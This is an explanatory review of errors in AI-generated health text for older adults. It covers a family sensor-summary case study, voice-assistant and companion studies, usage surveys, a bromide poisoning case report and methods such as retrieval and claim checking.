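At the first interview she complained that the summaries were inaccurate. But when she went through several days with the researchers, she confirmed only one factual error, a statement that she had gone back to sleep after 5:30 a.m. The rest was correct, which surprised her. She disliked being made to look housebound, the earlier example of accurate but misleading text. One summary called her "mostly sedentary" on a day when she had been out with the dog. "The summary makes it look like I do absolutely nothing," she said. She knew how she had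 spent the day but worried what her son would think.

This happened because the model wrote most about the places where it had the most data. Her kitchen had several sensors, but once she went out the system had only the watch's step count and a sensor near the front door. The team told the model to always mention when she left and returned, and gave it her 30-day averages to make it less likely to call an ordinary day inactive.

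At this stage she enjoyed the mistakes, and she opened the page each morning partly to see what the system had got wrong. When she was miserable with a cough and fever, the summary used the word "restful". She blamed the limits of the sensors, left the sentence in and messaged her son about her illness.

By the second interview she thought the summaries were improving, but she also expected more of them. She walks the dog three times a day, and once the summaries included one walk, she expected them to include all three.

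She next objected to the health section. The team had asked for fuller explanations of unusual readings, and one summary then reported that her heart rate had dropped to 54 beats a minute at 4 a.m., "significantly below" her 30-day average. This was true but easy to misread, because the heart normally slows during sleep. She feared that such sentences would alarm her son, but he gave this one a thumbs-up, reasonably assuming that she had been asleep.

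### How her routine became a false nap

The most annoying error came from an attempt to fix another. The summaries kept missing her walks, so the team added her daily routine, which included an early-afternoon nap, to the model's instructions and told it to match each activity to the most plausible pattern in the sensor data.

One Monday in July, the summary reported that she had napped when she was actually at the doctor's. It also said she had attended a yoga class listed on the community's calendar, but she had not gone. Li and colleagues think that the sensors recorded some movement around that time and that the model interpreted it as her usual nap. The dog may have caused the movement, since she later blamed it for a false report that she had woken at 4 a.m.

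As with the invented metformin dose, the model filled a gap with a plausible detail, in this case a nap, which the woman took on most days. The researcher who read the summaries before delivery did not catch the error, probably because a nap looked normal.

She sent her son a correction and added, "Maybe the summary should just say - mom woke up the a.m. Alive!" She told the researchers, "I guess I just need to accept the inaccuracies." She agreed that they did her no harm and could not explain why they annoyed her. Li and colleagues connect her annoyance to the fact that she had come to think of the summaries as being for her son, so a mistake now gave him a false account of her life.

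The team then rewrote the instruction to cover three situations:

| Sensor data | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| Plausible match with the routine | Name the activity and give the evidence |
| Ambiguous | Name the activity with light hedging |
| Missing or contradictory | Still name the activity, but state what evidence is missing or contradicts it |

Under the third rule, the nap still appears in the text when the sensors contradict it, and a busy relative might remember the nap and forget the qualification. Leaving out every unconfirmed activity would avoid this, but it would also remove any walk the sensors missed, and she would look housebound again. Because the sensors were patchy, the team had to choose between more false additions and more omissions.

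A few days later she told the researchers that the activity data seemed more accurate. This is one person's impression, and the team did not count errors before and after the change.

Although she accepted that errors would occur, she kept opening the summaries almost daily and reporting mistakes.

### A reader who could not check

The son had not been in the apartment, so he could not tell whether the nap had happened. He took his mother's message about it as partly a joke. "I'm pretty used to it at this point," he said of the summaries.

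He followed the heart and breathing figures closely and noticed some low breathing readings that his mother had missed, which they then discussed. He could check the numbers against common sense and earlier days, but he had nothing to check a sentence about how she had spent the afternoon against.

He also felt that the AI's phrasing could be alarming, but he had learned to look at the numbers and relax. That was reasonable with a healthy mother, but the same habit could delay his response if an alarming sentence one day described a real problem.

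His mother was therefore the main check on what the summaries reported about her day. But during one 24-day period the notification emails went to her spam folder, and she did not open the page on about a fifth of the days. Her son's copies still went out. When she noticed the false report about waking at 4 a.m., she told the researchers but did not delete the sentence or tell her son, so at least that error reached him uncorrected.

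She deleted only ten sentences in the three months, and not always because they were wrong. She deleted one about a spike in her heart rate so that he would not worry. Early on, he realised that he would not know if she had removed something, and said he would be fine with that.

None of this caused harm. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a family that had little need for care, and describe it as almost a least-likely case for serious tension. One family can show that these problems happen, but not how often. The recorded errors are also mostly ones the mother noticed. If she had dementia, she might not remember whether she had napped, and nobody involved could reliably correct the text.

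### Voice assistants in older people's homes

Older people had unreliable assistants at home before LLMs became common there. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, placed Amazon's Alexa in 15 homes for four weeks. The residents were aged 66 to 94, and some were in assisted living. A recorder captured each exchange and the ten seconds after it, so the researchers could hear how people reacted.

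Of 2,552 exchanges with Alexa, 632 (about 25%) contained an error. More than half of the 43 health questions failed. The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout the month, so practice did not help much. People recognised about 80% of the errors, but most of these were obvious. Alexa often failed to respond, apologised, or answered a different question. When one man asked which cancer the sweetener aspartame causes, Alexa gave a general explanation of how cancer starts, and he called it a "circular idiot". A fluent answer that named the wrong cancer would have been much harder to catch, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how many errors people would notice in health text written by an LLM.

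People often reacted mildly, and only 87 of the errors drew any spoken reaction. They said "no" 27 times and interrupted 21 times, but they also laughed 14 times and thanked Alexa six times. Many people tried again, so silence did not always mean acceptance. Mahmood and colleagues counted each error and its follow-up attempts as one problem and found 346 problems, of which people eventually solved 46%.

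In the third week, the researchers added a version of ChatGPT that people could use through Alexa. Residents of only four homes tried it, mostly around the day it arrived, and others found it cumbersome to open. The recorded failures mainly involved Alexa's voice input and trouble leaving the ChatGPT mode. Seven of the questions were about health, including one from a woman whose sleep medicine was not working. The study's error categories covered conversational failures but not fluent advice that was medically wrong.

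People with mild cognitive impairment had a harder time with medication reminders. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on a 20-week study of seven such people and their care partners. The system reminded them to take their medicine and asked whether they had. Some questioned it, asking "Are you sure I have not taken it?", but it could not explain its reasoning. About 38% of all interactions came from misunderstandings of this kind. It is encouraging that people with impaired memory challenged the system, but someone who is unsure whether they have taken a tablet may have no better source than the reminder. If the reminder is wrong, they could take a second dose.

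Zubatiy and colleagues also found that heavy use sometimes came from people repeating requests that had failed. High use in any of these studies is therefore weak evidence that people were satisfied or trusted the text.

### Newer companions, care calls and health coaches

LLM-based systems for older people have multiplied since then, and they generally get good ratings. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it compares what people thought of a system with what it did. Over three days, 80 adults aged 65 to 80 talked to ARC, a voice coach that ran on a version of GPT-4o. They completed 473 sessions on subjects such as memory, exercise and social life.

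Each session had a list of required steps, such as finding out what motivates the person or agreeing on a plan of action. The researchers used another LLM to check the transcripts for these steps. ARC completed more than 90% of the steps in its check-ins on mood and memory, but only 59% in sessions on social life and 54% in sessions on physical health. Participants still rated ARC's usefulness between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5, depending on the day. They had little chance of noticing the gaps, because nobody had shown them the list and the conversation flowed well without the missing steps.

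People also felt that ARC tailored its replies to their health, preferences and abilities. But when the researchers compared the replies with participants' profiles on the same subject, each person's replies were only slightly more similar to their own profile than to other people's. Readers' feeling that a reply is tailored to them is therefore poor evidence that the system used their details.

These results have limits. The missing steps were parts of a coaching method, so leaving them out would usually make a session less helpful rather than dangerous. Humans checked the LLM's grading of just 12 conversations. Of the participants, 89% had already used an LLM-based assistant, and Viranda and colleagues did not study people with diagnosed cognitive impairment as a group.

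Other recent projects have concentrated on loneliness, mood and whether people like the system:

- Noufi and Ravi (2026), in *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, tested weekly AI calls that imitated the voice of someone the person knew. The calls were feasible, but loneliness did not change significantly.
- Kilavuz, Akşan and colleagues, in *Turkish-language Large Language Model-supported Voice Companion for Cognitive Monitoring*, gave a daily companion to older people living alone. Average scores on a 15-point depression scale fell from 4.5 to 2.3, but without a control group the companion may not have been the cause.
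- Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, combined focus groups with home use in the UK and Japan, and examined whether people found the robot acceptable.
- MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, went to eight people with early-stage dementia for about a month. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, they wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation.

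A trial in Korea has a stronger design. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, an entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical trials, describes a plan to randomly assign people to 12 weeks of LLM care calls or to usual care. The trial will measure loneliness, wellbeing, and physical and cognitive function. Those outcomes could show whether the calls help overall, but not how often the calls contained wrong information.

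Error counts are rare in dementia research. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had measured hallucinations or error rates.

Newer designs may make errors harder to count. Zubatiy and colleagues are testing Robin, an LLM assistant that speaks to residents of an assisted living community twice a day, with reminders and news of local activities. Residents can benefit without replying, but when they don't reply, the usage record looks the same whether they heard a correct reminder, accepted a wrong one or were out of the room.

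### What error tolerance changes

A benefit of tolerating errors is that people keep using an imperfect but useful tool. The mother and son both asked to keep the summaries when the study ended. He had learned about outings and community events he would not otherwise have heard of, and she had a simple way to let him know she was up.

The danger is that people may also check less, since someone who has seen fifty harmless mistakes has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) offers indirect support for this. Community health workers in the study followed 85% of a set of chatbots' correct answers and 59% of the incorrect ones. Familiarity and liking made them less critical. A chatbot styled after a health department seemed less familiar, so they paused to compare its advice with their own knowledge and followed only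 9% of its wrong answers. However, the familiarity in this study came from how the chatbots presented themselves, not from months of small errors.

It is unclear from the case study whether the mother and son paid less attention over time. On days when they logged in, the mother's visits to the page fell from an average of 1.21 to 1.00, and the son's from 1.33 to 1.06. But the son explained that he had often logged in twice because he forgot he had already looked, and the mother, who had seen the most errors, was still catching them in the final months.

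Faults can also go unrepaired when people tolerate errors. The team learned about the sensor imbalance and the false nap because the mother complained. If she had said nothing, the model might have kept reporting naps whenever she was out in the early afternoon. Most people who use a commercial product have no researcher asking them about mistakes every fortnight, so reporting a mistake takes more effort than ignoring it.

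Finally, an error that the older person tolerates may mislead someone else. In a family summary, false reassurance is probably the most dangerous kind of error. The son valued sentences saying that his mother appeared to be in good health, but on the day she had a fever, he learned of it from a message she sent him herself. A frailer person, or one confused by an infection, might not have sent it.

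### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 texts, of which 100 contain one error each, and that five of those errors are serious. If a reader catches a share *c* of all errors, serious and minor alike, the number of serious errors missed is

$$M = 5 \times (1-c)$$

| | Reader who catches 60% | Reader who catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
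| Serious errors missed, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |

The second reader misses twice as many serious errors as the first, although the system is no worse. The chance of missing an error is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The risk is this chance multiplied by the other factors, so it also doubles if those factors stay the same.

If readers check less carefully as a model improves, they could lose the benefit of the improvement. Suppose a new version cuts serious errors from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 texts, but the reader now catches 20% of them instead of 60%. The reader still misses two errors per 1,000 texts. An audit of the new version would show half as many serious errors, even though the person at home is no better protected.

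The example also shows why people relax. Only one error in 20 is serious, so a reader who assumes that any given error is trivial will be right 95% of the time. Someone who reads one text a day would encounter a serious error only about once every 200 days.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 60% of errors. A reader who checks every text will catch 60% of the errors, and one who checks a third of them will catch 20%. Over the 1,000 texts, the first reader spends about 33 more hours checking and catches two additional serious errors. Many people would not think that worthwhile for summaries of their step counts, but most would if the errors were about a blood thinner.

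### When tolerance is reasonable

The arithmetic depends on a tolerant reader missing serious and minor errors at the same rate. If people let trivial mistakes pass but still catch 60% of the serious ones, they miss two serious errors, the same number as the careful reader.

Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when more is at stake. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people who use AI to describe images. They were confident and wanted short answers when little was at stake, but some compared several apps when accuracy mattered. Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, interviewed eight heart patients aged 64 to 82, who prioritized how their bodies felt over what their devices reported. How a person feels is a sensible check on a claim about tiredness or pain, but it would not catch a wrong statement about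 high blood pressure, which usually causes no symptoms.

Selective checking works only if readers can recognise which errors are serious. In the invented medicine paragraph, the minor mistake about breakfast was easier to spot than the doubled dose of apixaban. The seriousness of an error can also depend on the reader. A falsely reported nap did not matter for a healthy woman of 81, but it could mislead a family watching for drowsiness after a change of medicine.

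Holding all text to the same standard would therefore make little sense. *Large language models for late-life depression* argues that general educational answers may tolerate modest omissions, especially if they state their limits, but that answers about suicide risk, sudden confusion or harm from medicines need a much higher standard. By that reasoning, the mother was right to tolerate an error about a bedtime, though an error about a dose would have been unacceptable.

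Being too intolerant of errors can also cause harm. In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) review research on assistants that remember earlier conversations, and report that wrong recall frustrates people and makes the assistant less believable. Someone who gives up on a reminder system after a few silly mistakes also loses the correct reminders. If those reminders were preventing missed doses, giving up could do more harm than the errors did.

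No published study appears to show that tolerating small errors leads to injury. The home studies would probably have missed such an effect because they were short or small and mostly enrolled fairly healthy people. Researchers could test this directly by giving older readers summaries about a fictional person for several weeks, with many small errors in one randomly chosen group's summaries and few in the other's. They would then show both groups the same serious error and compare how many people in each caught it.

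Living with error-prone summaries could make older people more careful or less careful. *Say It My Way* cites earlier reports that new users of AI image descriptions accept them without checking until they learn the common error patterns. Small mistakes may therefore keep some readers alert. If so, the people most likely to miss a serious error would be those whose system had rarely been wrong before.

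## Surveys of use and reports of injury

The risk product gives the chance of an injury from one answer. The number of people injured also depends on how many answers people read, and surveys are the main way to estimate that. Surveys can reach thousands of people, but they depend on what those people noticed and remember. Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, can show that an injury happened but not how common such injuries are.

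### How many older people ask AI about health

Older Americans use AI for health questions less than younger ones do, but estimates for them vary widely. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults and asked the chatbot users among them whether they ever used chatbots for any of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms. Pew's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely…* reports that 44% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those aged 65 and over.

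Turchioe and colleagues got a much higher figure. In their survey of 574 US adults aged 50 and over, 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information, including the 19% who had done so only once or twice. This fairly describes well-connected people in their fifties, but not people in their eighties. The researchers recruited participants through the online panel Prolific, and 93% went online more than once a day. The average age was 58. Only 42 participants were 70 or older, and 23 of them had used ChatGPT for medical information.

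AARP, an organisation for Americans over 50, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked an AI tool a health question. The share of the whole age group is lower, because not everyone in it uses AI. Only 11% had shared documents such as test results with an AI tool, and 4% had connected their medical records or wellness apps, so most older users seem to get answers based only on what they type.

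The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging found in February 2025 that 14% of people aged 50 to 97 had ever received health information from AI. The question covered voice assistants such as Alexa as well as chatbots, so the share for chatbots alone was probably lower. Use has grown quickly since then. Polls by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that the share of adults of all ages using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

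Two other national surveys are useful mainly for their data on what people did after reading an answer: an earlier KFF poll (2026) and the survey reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI…* (2026).

| Survey | Date | People | Use that the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging | February 2025 | 2,883 aged 50–97 | Ever receiving health information from spoken or typed AI | 14% |
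| West Health and Gallup | October–December 2025 | 5,660 adults | Using an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| Turchioe and colleagues | Published January 2026 | 574 aged 50 and over | Ever using ChatGPT for medical information | 63% |
| AARP | February 2026 | 1,031 aged 50 and over | Ever asking an AI tool a health question | 41% of AI users |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Seeking physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
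| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 adults | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Ever using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34%; 17% at 65 and over |

These figures probably leave out many people who read AI summaries in search results. In the earlier KFF poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, more than twice the share who had used AI. Some of them must have read an AI summary without counting it as using AI. An older person who has never opened a chatbot could easily answer "no" to every question in the table despite having read these summaries.

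The surveys also miss some of the people most at risk. AARP's panel and the Michigan poll both covered people living in households, so neither represents nursing home residents well. People with dementia are less likely to complete a questionnaire, or to remember what they read last month.

### Visits that people skipped

West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations concerned with ageing and the cost of care, ran its survey with the polling company Gallup. The survey asked people whether, in the past 30 days, they "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Fourteen per cent said yes (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

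The 14% who skipped a visit because of AI are a share of recent users of AI for health, not of all adults. (Coincidentally, 14% of recent users also said they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit.) West Health converts the figure into roughly 14 million people, but it estimates that just over 66 million people use AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The question probably went to a wider group, since it had 2,407 respondents, or 43% of the sample, while only 25% of adults were health users in the headline result. Depending on which base is right, between 3.5% and 5.3% of US adults skipped a visit in a month because of AI.

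Skipping a visit does not necessarily lead to injury, since some of the visits would have been unnecessary. The question also did not cover what the AI text said or whether it was right. West Health reports that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but the question allowed only yes or no, so the 84% may be the people who answered no. Many of them may have had no reason to see a doctor that month.

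Older people are probably less likely to skip care after getting health advice from AI. In the earlier KFF poll, 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among people aged 30 and over. Younger users were also much more likely to say they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. But a missed appointment about breathlessness is usually more dangerous at 80 than at 25, so skipped care could cause as much harm among older people even if it is less common.

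Eleven per cent of recent users told West Health and Gallup that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure cannot replace an audit because it leaves out people who believed unsafe advice and may include people who rejected good advice.

### How many people check

When asked about physical health, 58% of AI users in the earlier KFF poll said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This is an upper limit on the share who checked the chatbot's answer with a professional, because some would have had an appointment anyway and may not have mentioned the chatbot.

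Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked people directly whether they checked the health information they found. Of the 297 people surveyed in May 2024, 63 had used an LLM chatbot for health information. Just 19.4% of these said they had cross-checked it, and 48.4% said they had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The 19.4% is only 12 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 31%. The full sample had an average age of 36, and far fewer people used chatbots for health then than now.

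In a May 2026 KFF poll, 36% of people who used social media for health information said they checked it with a doctor most or all of the time. KFF's summary suggests that confidence may explain why few users of social media and AI check what they read, but the poll's results on checking cover only social media, not AI.

In the Michigan poll, half of people over 50 were not confident that they could tell when AI information was wrong. The share was 57% among those in fair or poor physical health and 49% among those in better health. The University of Michigan's *Most older adults don't trust AI-generated health information* also describes an earlier poll, in which 20% had little or no confidence that they could spot health misinformation from any source. That share was higher among people with poor memory or a disability.

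*Older adults don't trust AI-generated health information* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 74% of the 3,379 people in the earlier poll had little or no trust in health information from AI. The figure in the 2025 poll was 46%, but that poll asked about AI information in general, so the drop does not show that trust in AI health information has grown.

Doubt may protect people if it makes them ask a pharmacist. People who had used AI were more confident in both the Michigan and KFF polls, but nobody tested whether they were better at finding mistakes. One of the studies in Alabri's review found that confidence and skill do not always match.

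### Older people who take readily to AI

For *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026) collected 860 usable questionnaires from people aged 61 to 76, mostly in large Chinese cities, who had all used generative AI for health advice on their own. Nearly two-thirds did so at least three times a week, and 29% described their health as poor. The researchers argue that being good with a phone does not make someone good at judging an answer, so confident users may meet more errors and rely on them too much.

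The questionnaire measured reliance with three statements, including "I am accustomed to following health advice generated by generative AI directly." Another was that checking several sources is unnecessary because the AI has already made things clear. Agreement with such statements is a reasonable sign of over-reliance. In the statistical model, however, greater reliance was associated with *better* health decisions (standardised coefficient 0.23). Discernment, meaning scrutiny of the AI's advice, had a weaker association with better decisions (0.10).

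The reason may be that participants rated their own decisions. They agreed or disagreed that their physical condition had improved, that they felt confident in their choices, and that AI helped them avoid false health practices. A person who followed bad advice and had not yet noticed any harm would score well. Nobody compared the advice with medical evidence or with the person's records.

Respondents may also have tended to agree with whatever the questionnaire proposed. People who reported relying on AI without checking also tended to report questioning its reliability (a correlation of 0.32), though the two would seem to conflict. All ten scales were positively correlated. Chen and colleagues recruited through social networks, community centres and universities for older people, so even a sound result would apply mainly to active city dwellers. The study gives good reasons to worry about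 over-reliance among capable older users, but does not measure how often such reliance leads to a wrong decision.

### Benefits that people report

Most users are satisfied with the health information they get from chatbots, but many only moderately. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 12% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely helpful, 34% very helpful and 48% only somewhat helpful. In the earlier KFF poll, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied.

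Raynes and Maese report that, among people who had used AI for health information, 46% felt more confident talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Among recent users, 42% had turned to AI outside normal hours and 18% had done so because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Without a chatbot, people in that position might have received no advice.

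These reports have the same weakness as reports of harm, because few people can know what would have happened otherwise. A test that somebody was glad to avoid could have been useful. Chan and colleagues' experiment also showed that high ratings are weak evidence that people understood what they read. The gain in confidence is easier to believe, because people can judge well how confident they feel.

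### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented injury is the poisoning of a 60-year-old man, which his doctors describe in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

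He then went to an emergency department, afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of medical or psychiatric illness, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but his chloride reading was 126 mmol/L (the normal range is 98 to 108). The reading was falsely high because the laboratory's sensor registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

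The doctors worked out the likely cause with poison control specialists after ruling out other explanations for the odd blood results. His bromide level was later measured at 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the reference range of 0.9 to 7.3 mg/L. He could tell them about the salt, and about the acne, tiredness, poor sleep and unsteadiness he had recently noticed, only as he improved. He stayed in hospital for three weeks and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

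The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, and they write that they will never know for certain what it contained. From the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This shows only that he could have received such an answer.

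Later accounts make a stronger claim than the clinical report supports. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the swap, and DeVerna and colleagues describe him as following its advice. The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide poisoned him, but the evidence about ChatGPT is his own account, given while he was recovering from psychosis. He also distilled his own water and ate an extremely restrictive diet that had left him deficient in several vitamins, so he might have tried something risky without a chatbot.

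If the reply really was about cleaning, it may have been accurate but incomplete. A question about why he wanted to replace chloride might have prevented the poisoning.

The man was younger and healthier than most readers at risk, and his blood test suggested normal kidney function. The kidneys remove bromide from the body, so the same experiment would probably have been more dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

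Newer chatbots may handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking four of them this question and five common health questions in October 2026. None repeated the bromide error, and Illingworth mainly criticized the answers for omissions. The test was small and informal, and nobody can repeat the man's question exactly because his wording is lost.

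### Other reports, and the problem of cause

Other reports are harder to interpret. DeVerna and colleagues cite a July 2026 New York Times story about a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT led to a man's near-fatal health crisis. This is an allegation, and the company can contest both what the chatbot wrote and whether it caused the illness. But the court case may reveal the conversation, which the bromide patient's doctors could not do.

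Cause is even less certain when the suspected injury is to a person's mental state, because no test can show that a conversation caused a delusion in the way that a blood test can identify bromide. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear how far such cases are new illness and how far they are existing problems getting worse. The woman was young, and her case did not involve a wrong answer to a medical question.

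DeVerna and colleagues describe a May 2026 ruling in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. The ruling is preliminary and concerned damage to reputations. The publishers could recognise the claims as false because the claims were about them. A patient who reads a wrong statement about a drug usually lacks such direct knowledge and is therefore much less likely to complain.

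The news agency AP (2026) gives an example of use that would be unlikely to produce any report. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. Nothing in her account suggests that she was harmed, but if a symptom turned out to be serious, her doctor might not know that she had consulted a chatbot.

### Harms that leave no record

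DeVerna and colleagues argue that such cases are part of a larger problem that existing institutions cannot detect. To attribute an injury to an AI answer, an investigator needs the answer, but companies do not give outside researchers a way to collect users' conversations. When people run an open model on their own computers, only they can see what it wrote.

Readers also have to suspect that something went wrong before they can report it. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a lump, they may be diagnosed a year later and never connect the delay with the conversation. A false claim on social media is even harder to trace, because the reader may not know that AI wrote it.

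A small calculation shows why published cases cannot give a rate. Let *K* be the number of published cases, *H* the number of injuries, *a* the chance that a doctor learns of the chatbot's part in an injury, and *b* the chance that the doctor then publishes the case. On average,

$$K = H\times a\times b \qquad\text{so}\qquad H\approx\frac{K}{a\,b}$$

If in half of all cases doctors learned that a chatbot was involved, and they published one in 20 of those, each published case would represent about 40 injuries. If they learned of it in one case in ten and published one in 500 of those, each would represent about 5,000. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured either rate.

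Some records do exist outside the platform, so DeVerna and colleagues' claim that there are none is too strong. A user can save a conversation and show it to a doctor, and the bromide case reached a medical journal. Surveys record some of what people noticed, including the 11% who believed they had received unsafe advice. But there is usually no record that connects a particular answer to a decision and then to an injury.

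Their argument also cannot show that hidden injuries are common. The same gap in the records hides benefits. If a man goes to hospital in time because a chatbot told him to, the records will probably list him as an ordinary emergency. The lack of records is a good reason to collect them, as DeVerna and colleagues propose, but it does not justify assuming either that chatbots are safe or that they injure many people.

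Harms to frail older people are probably more likely to go undetected. DeVerna and colleagues expect harms to be detected least often in vulnerable groups, whom researchers study less and who are less likely to be in follow-up care. The bromide patient recovered enough to explain what he had eaten and why. An 85-year-old with dementia who became confused after changing a dose might never be able to explain what had happened, and doctors could reasonably attribute the confusion to an infection or the dementia.

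## Changing how the text is written and checked

Injuries from AI health text are hard to trace, so it is better to catch mistakes before anyone reads them. Developers can give the model better sources, have software check the draft, make the chatbot ask questions before answering, or have a clinician approve each answer. Most of these methods are meant to lower *P(E)*, the chance that the text is wrong. However, researchers have tested them mainly on exam questions and hospital notes, and rarely on text written for frail older people.

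### Giving the model sources

Retrieval-augmented generation can draw on trusted documents, such as clinical guidelines, and on a reader's own details. It is often used to address outdated or invented facts, because adding a new guideline can change the answers without retraining the model.

Retrieval can fail at several points. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine each step of the process for 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1, answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for a quarter of the patients' questions, none were. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages it was given, and most of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant.

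The answers were slightly worse on average with retrieval. Without it, 68% of GPT-4o's answers were free of factual errors, compared with 62% with it. Chance may explain some of this difference of 12 answers in 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct. On the patients' questions, GPT-4o's completeness fell by about 8% with retrieval and its factuality by about 2%.

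Two extra steps, removing irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query, together raised Llama's score by up to 12 percentage points on one set of exam questions, compared with no retrieval. GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on three others, where it already scored well. Both models are old. A current model may choose better among passages, but it may also have less to gain from them.

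Sources can also contradict each other, a problem that *Contradictions in Context* (2025) studied using Australian medicine leaflets and research articles. Retrieval from general sources does little to prevent mismatches between the advice and the reader's circumstances, because even a perfect leaflet doesn't include which other tablets the reader takes.

### Retrieval from sensor data

Choube, Le and colleagues (2025), in *GLOSS*, reported a much larger failure of retrieval. GLOSS is a group of LLM agents that answers questions about data from phones and watches, and Li and colleagues used it to help write the daily summaries for the mother and son. The agents plan which data they need, write code to fetch and analyse it, and repeat this up to five times. GLOSS answered 87.93% of factual questions correctly, while a standard retrieval system using the same model, GPT-4o, answered 29.31%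 correctly.

The questions often required calculation, such as counting the calls someone made while connected to Wi-Fi. GLOSS answered them by running code on the raw data. The retrieval system turned the readings into sentences, found those most similar to the question, and had GPT-4o work out the answer from them. Searching for similar sentences is a poor way to collect every step a person took in a day. In one example, the retrieval system reported 419 steps taken while connected to Wi-Fi, and GLOSS reported 9,325. The retrieval system had also treated "not connected" as the name of a network.

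Choube and colleagues limit their warning to tasks that involve computation or combining several data streams, and the experiment does not show that retrieval fails in general. A question about whether a tablet is safe with alcohol may need only one passage from a leaflet, with no arithmetic. Like the baseline, GLOSS fetches data before it answers, so the experiment compared two ways of retrieving data, only one of which could calculate. The baseline was also a single simple design.

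The 87.93% is also weak evidence of the accuracy of a daily summary. Seven researchers wrote the questions, and one of the system's developers checked the answers to a sample of 60, although the percentages correspond to 51 and 17 correct answers out of 58. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the method the system had chosen, but the method could change between runs. When asked for a person's most mobile day, GLOSS counted steps in one run and used distance travelled in another. It gave the same answer three times in a row for only 66% of questions. Li and colleagues expected similar accuracy from their summaries, but their system still produced the false nap.

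Readers might not notice the difference in accuracy. On more open-ended questions, two annotators who did not know which system wrote each answer found no significant difference in clarity, relevance or use of domain knowledge.

### Splitting text into claims

Chan and colleagues split finished summaries into claims to score them. Software can use the same method to check a draft before anyone reads it. The developer can then have the system correct or remove any claim that the source does not support, or withhold the whole text.

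*MedScore* (2025) found that a general-purpose tool for splitting text into claims often produced invalid ones from medical answers written for patients. An instruction such as "take it with food" is neither true nor false, so the software must first rewrite it as a claim about how people should take the medicine. Repeated claims can also distort the score because the software counts the same fact several times.

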